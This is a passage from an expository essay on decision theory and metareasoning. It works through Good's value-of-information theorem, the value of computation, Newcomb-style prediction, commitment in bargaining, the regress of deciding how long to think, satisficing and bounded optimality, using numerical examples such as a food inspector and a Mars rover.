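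A reserve of 0.1 would limit the salesman to 10% in total, as long as his stories didn't also fit evidence she already had. It would be better for her to treat what he says as evidence with a source. For a hypothesis Y,

P(Y | he mentions Y) = P(he mentions Y | Y) × P(Y) / P(he mentions Y)

If he would mention Y whether or not it was true, the two probabilities of his mentioning it are equal and cancel out, so her credence in Y should stay at P(Y). The formula doesn't supply P(Y), which has to be the credence Y would have deserved if she had thought of it herself, not a flat 5% given to any hypothesis that someone mentions.

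Even a reasoner who gets every prior right can be manipulated by someone who chooses which hypotheses to tell her about. Suppose a used car makes a noise with ten equally likely causes, three harmless and seven serious. The buyer has thought of one serious cause, and the seller truthfully tells her about the three harmless ones. Even if she follows reverse Bayesianism exactly and keeps all the ratios correct, she will conclude that the noise has a 75% probability of being harmless, when the correct figure is 30%. She needs to find the causes the seller left out, perhaps by asking a mechanic she pays herself.

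If the stakes are high enough, a single suggested hypothesis may change a decision. In a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $5 and threatens to do enormous harm if he doesn't get it. Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing $10 trillion, and the listener thinks his threat has a one-in-a-billion chance of being true. Her expected loss from refusing is $10,000, so she should apparently pay. But she has considered only the possibility he described. He might instead do the harm only if she pays, and if this were equally likely, the two possibilities would cancel out.

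They may not be exactly equally likely, though, and with such large stakes a tiny difference in probability could still decide what she should do. Missing hypotheses are not the whole problem, because a reasoner with unlimited computing power would face the same difficulty if there were no limit to how bad she thought an outcome could be. She could ignore all probabilities below some threshold or limit how much any outcome can matter. Either rule would have to be strict enough to stop strangers from taking her money without making her ignore real warnings.

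It would also be a mistake to refuse to consider anything suggested by an interested party. Suppose a company that sells rival test strips tells the inspector that hers may be contaminated. Given its motive, the company might well have said this even if her strips were good. But contamination would explain her results equally well, whoever suggested it, and she can check for it by dipping an unused strip in clean water.

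## The value of thinking further before acting

It seems obvious that the inspector should dip an unused strip in clean water before she files her report, since this would take a minute and could stop her from reporting an innocent kitchen. In 1967 Good proved a general result behind this intuition, that someone who can make a free observation before choosing can expect to do at least as well as if she chose immediately. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that Savage had proved a version of the theorem in 1954, and that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched one in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

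### Good's theorem

Write P(h) for a person's credence that the world is in state h, and U(a, h) for how good the outcome is if she does a in that state. The expected utility of an act is its average value over the states, weighted by her credences. If she chooses now, she picks the act with the highest expected utility, so choosing now is worth

max over a of Σₕ P(h) U(a, h)

If she first makes an observation with possible results e, she will pick the best act for whichever result she gets. Before she looks, this plan is worth

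Σₑ P(e) × [max over a of Σₕ P(h | e) U(a, h)]

The theorem is that the second quantity is never smaller than the first. To prove it, call the act she would choose now a*. She could look, ignore the result and do a* anyway. That would be worth exactly as much as choosing now, because her credences after each possible result average out to her present ones. But she will choose the best act given each result, which is at least as good as a* for every result and therefore at least as good on average.

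In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximize total income. Choosing the best tax regime for each state separately gives at least as high a total as imposing one regime on the whole country, since the government could always choose the same regime everywhere.

They also give the example of a $1 bet at even odds on a horse, with a free tip available beforehand. Suppose the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and the bettor thinks the horse has a 60% chance after a favourable forecast and a 20% chance after an unfavourable one. Without the tip, she thinks the horse has a 40% chance and doesn't bet. With it, she bets only after a favourable forecast, which is half the time, and makes 20 cents on average per bet, so the tip is worth 10 cents. If the two chances were 45% and 35% instead, she would never bet, so the tip would be worth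 nothing even though it would still change her credence. In this theory, information has value only if it might change what she does.

The proof depends on several conditions:

- Looking costs nothing, in money, time or missed opportunities.
- Looking does not affect the states that determine how well her acts turn out, and it leaves her with equivalent acts to choose from.
- She will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act, and she is certain of this beforehand.
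- She evaluates every act using the same probabilities for the states, as Savage's theory requires.

Skyrms illustrates the second condition with a film comedy in which a man who has to keep a match dry is sure that it is dry because he lit it earlier to check. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* identifies a related assumption, that an act's value in a given state does not depend on whether the answer is true. Icard adds that some knowledge may be unpleasant in itself, which would also make the theorem fail.

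Ahmed and Salow argue that even a free and harmless look can be a bad idea if a person cannot tell exactly what she has learned. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions. Someone who glances at it can narrow the position down to three neighbouring ones, with the true position in the middle. If the hand points to 53, she can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she now thinks an even number is more likely, and she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the number is even, which loses. If the hand points to an even number, she will bet on odd and lose in the same way, so she would do better not to look.

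This example works only if she treats the three positions as equally likely and can't notice which three she is left with. If she gave most of her credence to the middle one, she would bet correctly. But the example still shows that Good's proof assumes that the possible results don't overlap and that a person knows which one she got.

### From looking to thinking

None of this requires the information to come from outside. Skyrms shows that the theorem also covers Good's dynamic probability, which changes through thought alone. The thinker doesn't have to know what kind of insight to expect. She only has to regard the coming change as a way of learning, which Skyrms states as a condition on her present credences:

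P(q | her final credences will be P*) = P*(q)

In words, if she supposes that thinking will leave her 80% sure of q, then on that supposition she is now 80% sure of q. Her present credence is therefore the average of the credences she might end up with. The value of the best available act is a convex function of her credences, so its average over several possible credences is at least as high as its value at their average. She can therefore expect to choose at least as well after thinking.

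The reasoner from earlier gives h a credence of 0.6. She thinks an hour's work has a 30% chance of yielding a proof and a 10% chance of yielding a disproof, and would otherwise leave her with a credence of 0.5. Somebody offers her a ticket for $70 that pays $100 if h is true. She would refuse it now, because it is worth only $60 to her. After an hour's work, she would buy it only if she had found a proof, and would then make $30. A 30% chance of making $30 is worth $9, so the hour is worth $9 to her, minus the value of whatever else she could have done with it.

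The condition fails for someone who expects thinking to mislead her. Skyrms's example is a prisoner who knows her captor is about to put a worm in her brain that will make her believe the opposite of whatever she observes. A more ordinary case is a person who knows she tends to talk herself into things. If she expects an hour's thought to make her surer that she should buy an expensive car, whether or not she should, the theorem gives her no reason to spend the hour thinking.

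Hacking used the theorem this way in his reply to Savage. One of his examples, which Icard describes, is a scientist who estimates a quantity by random simulation because the extra accuracy of an exact calculation isn't worth the wait. To see the arithmetic, suppose a man has to bet on which of two products of binary numbers is larger. A guess is worth 80 cents, and calculating first is worth $2.40 before costs. Each step costs him 25 cents. Calculating adds $1.60, which covers six steps ($1.50) but not seven ($1.75), so he should calculate if it takes six steps or fewer and otherwise guess.

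He may misjudge how many steps he needs. Suppose he expects five, but finds after doing them that he needs three more. If the unfinished calculation gives him no information about the answer, finishing it still adds $1.60 and costs only another 75 cents, so he should carry on. He would have been right to guess if he had known at the start that he needed eight steps, but he has now spent the first $1.25 whether or not he continues.

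### Defining the value of computation

Good argued in 1952 that a theory of rational behaviour should account for the time and effort spent reasoning, and in 1968 he applied decision theory to how a game-playing program should search for moves. In the late 1980s computer scientists turned this into a general method for metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, defined the expected value of a computation as the expected increase in the utility of the resulting decision, minus the utility lost through the extra computing.

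Write b for the reasoner's present beliefs and V(b) for the expected utility of the act that looks best given those beliefs. Let k(c) be the cost of a computation c, and b′ the beliefs it will lead to, which she cannot predict exactly. If she has to act straight after c, its value is

E[V(b′)] − V(b) − k(c)

where E is the average over the possible results. Usually she can go on thinking instead. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's definition, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes, allows for this by assuming that she continues in the best way after c. Let W(b) be the value of having beliefs b together with the option of further thought:

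W(b) = max { V(b), max over c of (E[W(b′)] − k(c)) }

The value of computation is then

VOC(c, b) = E[W(b′)] − k(c) − V(b)

The rule is to carry out the computation with the highest value, and to stop and act as soon as no computation has a positive value.

Horvitz and colleagues illustrate their version with a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program has to recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and doctors don't treat her immediately, she may have a cardiac arrest. If she isn't, a ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The program can calculate the probability of respiratory failure from her symptoms, but this takes time.

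Suppose the outcomes have these values on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Respiratory failure | No respiratory failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 80 | 60 |
| No ventilator | 0 | 100 |

Suppose also that the program assigns a 50% chance to the full calculation producing a probability of 10% and a 50% chance to it producing 70%. If it had to decide now, it should use the average, 40%. A ventilator is then worth 68 and no ventilator 60, so it would recommend the ventilator. If it could finish the calculation instantly, it would recommend no ventilator at 10%, which is worth 90, and a ventilator at 70%, which is worth 74. The average is 82, so an instant answer would be worth 14 more than deciding now. Horvitz and colleagues call this gain the expected value of perfect computation.

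But the patient gets worse while the program calculates. Suppose each minute of delay reduces the value of treating respiratory failure by 5. The expected loss per minute is then 3.5 if the answer is 70% and zero if it is 10%, or 1.75 on average. The program should therefore calculate first only if it can finish within eight minutes.

The value of perfect computation is the most that any amount of thinking can improve a decision, even for a reasoner that can't compute perfectly. The reasoner should therefore stop if the next step would sacrifice more value than this.

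### When one step looks worthless

The simpler formula, which values each computation as if it were the last, can undervalue thinking further. Suppose an agent has two options, A, which is worth 10, and B, which it currently estimates at 6. It can check B twice. The checks are independent, and each one moves the estimate for B up or down by 3 with equal probability and reduces the agent's total utility by 0.1.

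After one check, B will be at either 9 or 3. Both are below 10, so the agent will choose A whatever the check shows. The simple formula values the check at −0.1, and the agent stops and takes A. But if the first check brings B up to 9, a second will take it to either 12 or 6. At 12, the agent gains 2 by switching to B. The second check is therefore worth 1 on average at that point, or 0.9 after its cost. The agent always pays for the first check and has an even chance of wanting the second, so the whole plan is worth

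−0.1 + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.35

If the agent committed to both checks in advance, it would gain 2 a quarter of the time and lose 0.2 every time, for an expected net gain of 0.3. The other 0.05 comes from being able to stop after a bad first result. Icard distinguishes in general terms between a fixed sequence of computations and a strategy in which each step can depend on the results so far.

So the stopping rule is correct if the agent applies it with Russell and Wefald's full definition, but goes wrong if the agent looks only one step ahead. In that case the agent never finds out that B may be better, even though B is on its list.

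According to *Learning to select computations*, the one-step method is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. Otherwise, it makes the agent deliberate too little. The paper's example is an emergency manager who has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Because failing to evacuate a city that the tornado then hits would be very harmful, one simulation may not make her confident enough to decide against evacuating a city, but two or more might.

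The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that the value of information may not show diminishing returns, and that the first small amount may be worth nothing. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that this depends on how one measures the amount of information. One natural measure always gives diminishing returns, but another almost never does. So an agent can't assume that its own thinking has diminishing returns just because most things do.

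Working backwards from every possible sequence of computations, as in the definition of W(b), avoids the error. This is easy with two checks, but in realistic problems it usually takes far more computation than the original decision.

In 2012, Nicholas Hay and colleagues proposed a remedy that takes less computation, the "blinkered" approximation. For each option, it looks several steps ahead, considering only computations about that option, and compares the result with the current estimate of the best alternative. In the example, it finds the plan worth 0.35 because both checks are about B.

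The blinkered method can still fail when the decision depends on checking more than one option. Suppose the agent can check A once and B once, and each check moves that option's estimated value up or down by 3. Checking B alone can't raise it above A's 10, and checking A alone can't lower it below B's 6, so the method recommends neither check. But if A falls to 7 and B rises to 9, the agent gains 2 by switching to B. Checking A first, and B only if A falls, is again worth 0.35.

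*Learning to select computations* proposes a different method for estimating the value of a computation. The benefit of deciding straight after one computation underestimates what thinking can achieve, and the benefit of perfect information overestimates it. The method takes a weighted average of these two benefits and a third, the benefit of knowing everything relevant to the computation in question, then subtracts an estimated penalty for further computing. It learns the weights by practising on similar problems.

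For the agent with two checks on B, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 0.5, since a quarter of the time B turns out to be better by 2. The agent makes 1.5 checks on average, which subtracts 0.15, so putting all the weight on the upper limit gives 0.35, the correct answer. In the paper's test on choosing among several options, the method achieved 99.1% of the best possible performance and did significantly better than the one-step rule. The weights depend on the practice problems, though, and an agent that had practised where returns diminish would probably learn to stop too early in the two-check example.

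### Hypotheses that are not in the model

None of these methods would have helped the inspector before she thought of contaminated strips. Suppose that wrongly reporting a careful kitchen would do $100,000 worth of damage. Under her two original hypotheses, the chance that the kitchen is careful after five positive strips is about one in 3.2 million, so finding out for certain which hypothesis was true would be worth about 3 cents. This is the value of perfect computation. According to her model, no amount of thought could be worth more than this, and she should report the kitchen at once.

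Looking further ahead doesn't change this, because every future state of belief that she considers is a set of credences in the same two hypotheses. Because her model omits unlisted hypotheses, it also omits the possibility of finding one. Under this model, a search for new hypotheses will leave her beliefs unchanged, so E[V(b′)] equals V(b) and she calculates the value of the search as −k(c), whether or not there is something important to find.

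Good's theorem holds in her model but doesn't help her, because it guarantees only that a free search cannot lower her expected utility, and a search that takes time isn't free. Ahmed and Salow mention work by the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed in 1989 that the theorem can fail for people who process information imperfectly. He included failures of imagination among the causes.

One remedy is to include the discovery in the model without saying what the discovery will be. The inspector could reserve some credence for hypotheses she hasn't thought of, as Shimony and others proposed, and estimate from her records how often a search finds one that matters. Suppose that reporting the kitchen is worth 100 if her evidence is sound, and giving it a warning is worth 60 in any case. In one past case out of ten, an hour's search turned up a fault in the evidence that would have made a report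 worth −200. If a search always finds such a fault when there is one, then

- reporting now is worth (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × −200) = 70
- searching first is worth (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 60) = 96

An hour's search is therefore worth 26, minus the value of the time spent. She must also lower her estimate for reporting immediately from 100 to 70. Icard requires a reasoner's present estimate of an act to equal the average of the estimates she expects to have after thinking. If she kept her estimate at 100 while expecting one search in ten to reveal a disaster, she would contradict herself.

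The calculation requires numbers. A reasoner who assigns no likelihoods under the catch-all has imprecise beliefs, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for such beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories. Even a rough frequency is more useful to her than no number, though it is hard to choose which past cases to count.

Another remedy is to learn directly how valuable searching is. *Learning to select computations* cites evidence that people learn from experience to predict how useful a mental operation will be, using features of the task and their current beliefs. An inspector who had noticed that looking for another explanation tends to help when the results are surprisingly uniform could judge whether to search without any description of what she might find.

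However, this kind of learning can get stuck. An inspector who never searches can't learn what searching is worth, so her estimate will stay at zero. To correct it, she would have to search now and then even when it seemed pointless, at least while mistakes did little harm. A fruitless search is also only weak evidence that there was nothing to find, since she might have looked in the wrong place.

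### When others respond to the thinking

In all these cases, the worst that sound thinking can do on average is waste time, because the thinker can ignore a useless result. Thinking can do more harm when somebody else knows that she is going to think and acts on that knowledge, because ignoring the result doesn't undo what they have done.

The best-known examples come from Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person can take only the opaque box or take both. An experimenter has already predicted the person's choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that the person would take that box alone.

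Now suppose the chooser is a computer program and the predictor is a weaker one that can read the chooser's code. The chooser can run the predictor's whole program to find out what it predicted. Once the chooser knows the prediction, taking both boxes gives it $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, so it takes both. The predictor is too weak to run the chooser's calculation in full, but it can establish from the code that the chooser will take both boxes. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the chooser gets $1,000.

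A much simpler program that always takes only the opaque box would get $1,000,000. The stronger program gets $999,000 less, even if its calculation uses no time or other resources. Good's theorem requires that looking not affect the states that determine how well the acts turn out, and that condition fails here. The contents of the box are one of those states, and they depend on whether the chooser is a program that will do the calculation.

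The boxes are already full or empty when the chooser starts calculating, so the calculation can't change them. For a chooser in that position, the condition holds and the calculation does no harm. The harm comes from having been a program that was going to calculate. The condition fails for the programmer who decides what the chooser will do, and for a chooser that can still settle its policy before the predictor reads its code.

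The chooser might remedy this by deciding early. It could settle on taking one box at a stage of its reasoning that the predictor can follow, and use its remaining computing power for something else. This works only if the predictor bases its prediction on that stage and the chooser keeps to its decision. If the predictor's guess is fixed regardless of the chooser's reasoning, deciding early to take one box costs $1,000.

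Skyrms describes a version in which a different condition fails. The experimenter offers the person a free look inside the opaque box before she chooses, and warns her that the predictions are just as accurate for people who receive this offer. In evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed, a person evaluates an act using the probabilities of the states given that she does it. According to Skyrms, a person who follows this theory will presumably refuse to look. She knows that once she looks she will take both boxes, whatever she sees, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

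If the predictions are 90% accurate, taking only the opaque box without looking is worth $900,000 to her. Looking and then taking both is worth (0.1 × $1,000,000) + $1,000, or $101,000. She would pay up to $799,000 to avoid a free look. Good's proof does not apply to her because it assumes that the probabilities of the states don't depend on the act, and hers do. Many people find her refusal absurd and count it against the theory. Her defenders can answer that people who refuse to look leave with more money on average.

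Thinking can also do harm in bargaining when either party can commit to a position. Suppose two programs have to divide $100. Each makes a demand, and if the demands add up to more than $100, neither gets anything. If one visibly commits to demanding $80, the other can do no better than accept $20. If neither commits, they bargain and get $50 each.

A program that spends time working out its best position gives the other program time to commit first. This delay violates the condition in Good's theorem that looking be free, but an infinitely fast program could lose in the same way. If its opponent knows that it will find out about any commitment and respond sensibly, the opponent will demand $80, and the fast program will accept $20. If the program had instead committed itself to demanding $50 without looking, a sensible opponent would have had no reason to demand more than $50. The theorem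 fails here for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem, because it requires that looking not affect the relevant states. The opponent's demand is one of these states, and it depends on whether the opponent expects the program to look.

Both programs therefore have a reason to commit before they have thought. Suppose they must decide at the same moment whether to rush into a demand of $80, and each expects the other to rush with probability q. Rushing earns 80(1 − q) dollars on average, because it earns nothing if both rush. Waiting earns 20q + 50(1 − q) dollars on average. Rushing is better when q is below 60% and waiting is better when it is above, so if both rush with probability 60%, neither can gain by changing its behaviour. Each then gets $32 on average, instead of the $50 they would each get if both waited, and 36% of the time they both get nothing.

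They could do better by committing to a fair division rather than a greedy one. If both commit immediately to demanding half, they get $50 each. But they may have different ideas of what is fair. If one did most of the work to earn the money and commits to demanding $70, while the other commits to demanding $50, they again get nothing. An hour's discussion might well have settled the disagreement, but each had a reason to commit before it began.

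## Deciding how long to think when that decision also takes time

Russell and Wefald's rule is to stop thinking when no further computation is worth the time it takes. To apply it, a reasoner has to estimate what each computation is worth, and this takes time that she could have spent on the problem.

### The regress

Savage's bettor can win $100 for naming a remote digit of π, and a blind guess is worth $10 to her. Suppose she thinks that computing the digit is equally likely to take $20 or $500 worth of her time. The average, $260, is more than the $90 she would gain over guessing, so she should guess. But she has a friend who knows how long the computation takes. If he says it is short, she will compute the digit and end up with $80, and otherwise she will guess. His answer would raise her expected net winnings from $10 to $45, so she should call him if the call takes less than $35 worth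 of time.

She may also be unsure how long it will take to reach him. If it is equally likely to take $5 or $60 worth of time, the average is $32.50 and she should try. If she could find out beforehand which it was, she would call only in the $5 case. Knowing this would be worth another $12.50, but finding it out would also take time.

The general argument is this:

1. Thinking has a cost, so the best amount of thought is often less than the most she could do.
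2. Working out the best amount is also thinking, so it has a cost too.
3. She should therefore spend only the best amount of effort on working it out.
4. To find that amount she has to think again, and so on without end.

If she must finish each of these calculations before starting the one it is about, she will never name a digit. Hacking's proposal to blame people for not thinking when it would have been worth the effort has the same problem, because watching oneself for such failures also takes effort.

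The regress shows only that she has to stop somewhere without having worked out that it is the best place to stop. That doesn't rule out a sensible decision, because she can act at any moment, and all her thinking, at every level, can improve on a guess by at most $90. If each new question takes at least $1 worth of time, a plan to ask more than 90 of them is worse than guessing.

### How hard it is to ration thought

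Deciding how to ration limited thinking time can itself be very hard. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm study this problem in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*. For example, suppose someone has ten minutes to divide among three decisions. Six minutes' thought would improve one of them by $30, and five minutes' thought would improve each of the others by $24. Stopping early on any of them gains nothing. If she starts with the decision that gains most per minute, she makes $30 and has four minutes left, which is too little to improve either of the others. She would have made $48 by thinking about those two instead.

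With three decisions she can check every combination, but with thirty there are more than a billion. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that always solves large cases quickly. Good approximations exist, but someone with only ten minutes may not want to use them to run one.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* studies an agent whose surroundings change while it thinks, such as a Mars rover planning its route as a sandstorm approaches. At each moment the rover can follow its current plan or spend that time improving it. The best choice depends on where the rover is and how far its planning program has got, so Lin, Kolobov and colleagues treat each combination of the two as one state in a larger planning problem. They prove that solving this larger problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the planning program to the end.

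Lin and colleagues explain why this is little use to the rover. Their method builds the larger problem by running the planning program to the end and recording every stage, so the rover would finish planning before it knew how long it should have planned. Solving the larger problem also takes appreciably longer than solving the original one. The rover would therefore have to decide how to divide its time between the two, and they point out that this starts the regress.

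*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) makes the same point in terms of utility. If an agent subtracts the utility lost in evaluating its options from their value, it should also subtract the utility lost in calculating the result. The paper concludes that metareasoning can model some parts of complex decisions, such as a preliminary division of resources, but is not an adequate model of bounded rationality as a whole.

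### Whether the theory is inconsistent

Economists face a version of this problem when they try to explain imperfect choices. They may assume that people choose the best method of deciding, given the time and effort each method takes. But people who are too limited to choose the best action may also be too limited to choose the best method. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, tries to show that the assumption is consistent.

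In Lipman's example, a man can take either $100 or an unknown amount, which is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The man can see the number, so in a sense he has all the information he needs, but he doesn't know what it implies. Like Hacking, Lipman represents this by letting the man treat both answers as possible, although one of them is logically impossible.

The theorist then builds up the man's options in stages, starting with the two actions and adding every procedure for choosing between them, such as testing the number on a computer. The man may not know how long the test takes or whether his computer can run it, so the theorist adds this uncertainty to the model, then every procedure for reducing it, and so on. Lipman asks whether this process ever reaches a fixed point, where the options include every way of reducing the man's uncertainty and the model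 covers all his uncertainty about those options.

The finite stages are not enough in general, because a procedure could use a computation from stage one, then one from stage two, and so on without limit. No finite stage contains such a procedure. Lipman therefore continues the construction beyond the finite stages, using the transfinite numbers of set theory, and proves that a long enough sequence of stages always reaches a fixed point.

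He needs to limit how many aspects of the man's uncertainty a single computation can draw on, because otherwise there would always be more computations than states of uncertainty. Three possible states allow eight yes-or-no computations, and an infinite set of states also allows more computations than it has states. But the limit can be a very large infinite number, so it excludes hardly anything a real person could do.

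Lipman says that at the fixed point, the theorist can assume the man takes the option he believes is best, because his options already include every way of improving that belief. The man doesn't have to think through the infinite sequence himself. This answers Savage's worry that allowing for the time and effort thinking takes might lead to paradox, at least in that a consistent model exists.

The result doesn't show the man what to do, however. Lipman stresses that the proof doesn't construct the fixed point and takes the man's beliefs about his options as given. If those beliefs can be anything, almost any behaviour counts as choosing what seems best, and Lipman accepts that theorists must add assumptions to get useful results. The model also assumes that the man has some view of every option, including every way of thinking about the problem. The food inspector had no view about checking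 her test strips for faults, because the idea had not occurred to her.

Someone in the man's position could probably decide using one easily obtained fact. Only about one in 1,150 numbers of around 500 digits is prime, so he should take the unknown amount unless somebody picked the number to trick him. Working out whether to run a primality test would waste time.

### Accepting the first option that is good enough

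Simon proposed that people with limited time set a standard, called an aspiration level, and take the first option that meets it instead of looking for the best one. He called this satisficing.

Suppose a person looks at flats one at a time, and the value of each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Looking at a flat costs 0.02. If she accepts the first one above 0.8, each flat has a 20% chance of being good enough, so she looks at five on average and pays 0.10. The flat she accepts is worth 0.9 on average, which leaves her with 0.80. Other standards would give her less:

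| Accept the first flat above | Flats seen on average | Average value | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

The satisficer also does better than someone who decides in advance how many flats to see and then takes the best one. That method works best with six flats, which leaves 0.74 on average. The satisficer can stop early when she is lucky, and she needs only one comparison per flat to decide whether to stop.

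The obvious objection is that she still has to choose the standard of 0.8. It is the best standard because, when she already has a flat worth 0.8, looking at one more would gain exactly 0.02 on average, which equals the value she gives up by looking. To work this out she has to know how the values of flats are distributed, and then she is optimizing again, this time over standards instead of flats. If she is wrong about the distribution and no flat in the city is worth more than 0.7, she will never stop looking.

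A partial answer is that she doesn't need the exact figure. Any standard between 0.7 and 0.9 leaves her within 0.05 of the best result, so a rough guess from experience will do. Simon also thought that people lower their standards when a search goes badly, which would keep her from searching forever. She would still have to decide how quickly to lower them, but a rough answer is probably enough there too.

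Satisficing works less well when there are unconsidered alternatives. The inspector was almost certain that the kitchen was careless, which would meet any standard for confidence. She would have kept looking only if her standard had measured how well the hypothesis predicted her results, since five positive strips were very unlikely even from a careless kitchen.

### Fixed rules and interruptible methods

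One can also stop the regress with a rule that takes almost no effort to apply, such as thinking for five minutes or listing three alternatives. But a fixed rule gives every decision the same amount of thought, regardless of the stakes or the urgency.

The loss can be large. In one test in *Learning to select computations*, a program chose among two to five options, each with an unknown chance of giving a reward of 1. It could first run up to 24 simulated trials, each of which reduced its score by an amount that varied from one test to the next. A program that always ran as many trials as possible scored 0.20 on average after these deductions. Choosing at random would have scored 0.50. The best possible policy, which stopped when further trials were no longer worth the deduction, scored 0.66.

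But adjusting the amount of thought is worthwhile only if the adjustment itself takes little computation. Icard simulated a program that sees a few objects, sorts them into groups, and predicts a hidden feature of a new object. The program can store one or more possible groupings at once. With three objects, it predicted correctly 57.3% of the time with one grouping and 60.8% with ten.

Suppose a correct prediction earns 100 points, and keeping a grouping in mind costs 0.1 points in half of all cases and 3 points in the other half. Icard's success rates then give these average earnings:

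| Groupings kept | Before costs | When each costs 0.1 | When each costs 3 | Average after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 54.3 | 55.8 |
| 2 | 59.6 | 59.4 | 53.6 | 56.5 |
| 5 | 60.6 | 60.1 | 45.6 | 52.9 |
| 10 | 60.8 | 59.8 | 30.8 | 45.3 |

The best fixed number is two, which scores 56.5. A program that keeps five groupings when the penalty per grouping is low and one when it is high scores 57.2. Adjusting the number therefore gains 0.7 points per prediction, so a program that lost a full point working out which case it was in would do better to keep two every time. Chance could also explain part of these small differences, since with 10,000 runs each success rate could easily be off by half a point. However, more groupings gave better predictions in every setting Icard tried.

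Icard tentatively concludes that a program with one grouping, or perhaps a few, makes the best use of limited resources. Adam Sanborn and colleagues found in 2010 that a model with one grouping matched people's behaviour better than a model with a hundred. But Icard's conclusion depends on the penalty for computing a second grouping being more than 1–2% of the value of a correct prediction, and nobody has measured that penalty for the brain. Icard acknowledges that this is an empirical question.

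In 2009 Edward Vul and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about sampling. They considered a reasoner who draws some hypotheses at random in proportion to their probabilities, then takes the action that does best across those hypotheses. Icard reports that if each draw takes time, it is often best to draw only one.

Suppose one of two hypotheses is true, and the probability of the first is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A reasoner who guesses is right half the time. If she draws one hypothesis at random according to the probabilities and bets on it, she is right two-thirds of the time on average. Betting on the majority of three draws raises this to 70%, and five draws to 71%. Unlimited draws would raise it only to 75%, so the first draw provides most of the benefit. If acting takes as long as 20 draws, then in the time it takes to make 1,000 draws she can get about 32 decisions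 right using one draw for each, 30 using three, or 25 by guessing. In this example, one draw is best whenever acting takes between 3 and 39 times as long as a draw.

The result depends on the mistakes being about equally bad. Suppose an action usually gains $1 but has a 1% chance of losing $1,000. It loses about $9 on average, so the reasoner should refuse it. If she makes only one draw, though, she will miss the possible loss 99 times out of 100 and accept. She needs 69 draws for an even chance of thinking of it. Icard also cautions that these results compare sampling programs only with one another. In one of his tests, a program that counted what it had seen before did better than sampling with five groupings.

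Sampling does have the advantage that a reasoner can stop at any time and use the draws she has. Computer scientists call a method an anytime algorithm if it gives a usable answer whenever it is interrupted and tends to give a better one the longer it runs. Trial division is not an anytime algorithm, because someone who stops before reaching 83 has found no factors of 8051.

Lin and colleagues use an anytime planner that keeps an upper limit on the average cost of its current plan. The limit never rises, and the agent can stop planning early and use the current plan. Suppose three seconds of planning lower a rover's limit from 100 to 80, then to 70, then to 65. Each improvement is half the one before, so the next should be about 2.5. If another second of delay adds 4 to the cost, the rover should set off.

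This rule needs very little calculation. It looks only one step ahead, but the agent repeats the estimate at every step and can revise its decision. Lin and colleagues report that their methods did well in simulated problems despite this short lookahead, particularly where there was a lot to gain from choosing well between planning and acting.

Stopping when progress slows is risky if the search is for a hypothesis nobody has thought of yet, because a new idea can suddenly change the answer. The inspector's work would have looked finished until she thought of the strips.

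### Judging the program instead of the decision

In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard called bounded optimality, which judges the whole program that makes decisions about thinking rather than each decision. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment. Time the program spends deciding how long to think counts against it like any other time.

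Suppose a program faces 100 problems, 80 of them easy and 20 hard, and earns $10 for each correct answer. A guess is right 90% of the time on easy problems and 50% on hard ones. Thinking costs $2 per problem and always gives the right answer. Checking whether a problem is hard costs 30 cents.

- A program that always guesses earns $820 on average.
- A program that always thinks earns $800.
- A program that checks first and thinks only about the hard problems earns $850.

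If checking costs 70 cents instead, the last program earns only $810, and the program that always guesses earns the most of the three. Its guesses on the 20 hard problems look like mistakes when judged one at a time, because thinking would have gained $3 more on each. But the program has no cheap way to tell which problems are hard, and the other two programs earn less overall.

Bounded optimality ends the regress for the program, which can have a good stopping rule without proving that the rule is good. But somebody still has to find the program, and that designer must also decide how long to look. A defender can reply that the designer searches only once. In the example, checking first earns 30 cents more per problem than guessing when the check is cheap, so $3,000 spent on finding that program pays for itself after 10,000 problems. This reply works well for a program that will solve millions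 of problems, but poorly for a person who has to make a single unusual decision.

The standard also depends on which problems the program will face. If strips are almost always sound, an inspector who never questions hers may be following the best policy, even though she will report an innocent kitchen when one is faulty. That seems the right verdict about her policy. But a designer who hasn't thought of contaminated strips either will leave them out when comparing policies, so bounded optimality moves the problem of unconsidered alternatives to the designer without solving it.

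A designer can avoid some of the work by letting the program learn its stopping rule from practice. *Learning to select computations* tested this on a program that gathers evidence before making a yes-or-no prediction. The learned rule earned at most 5.19% less than the best possible policy, and on average 20.3% more than a rule that looks only one step ahead.

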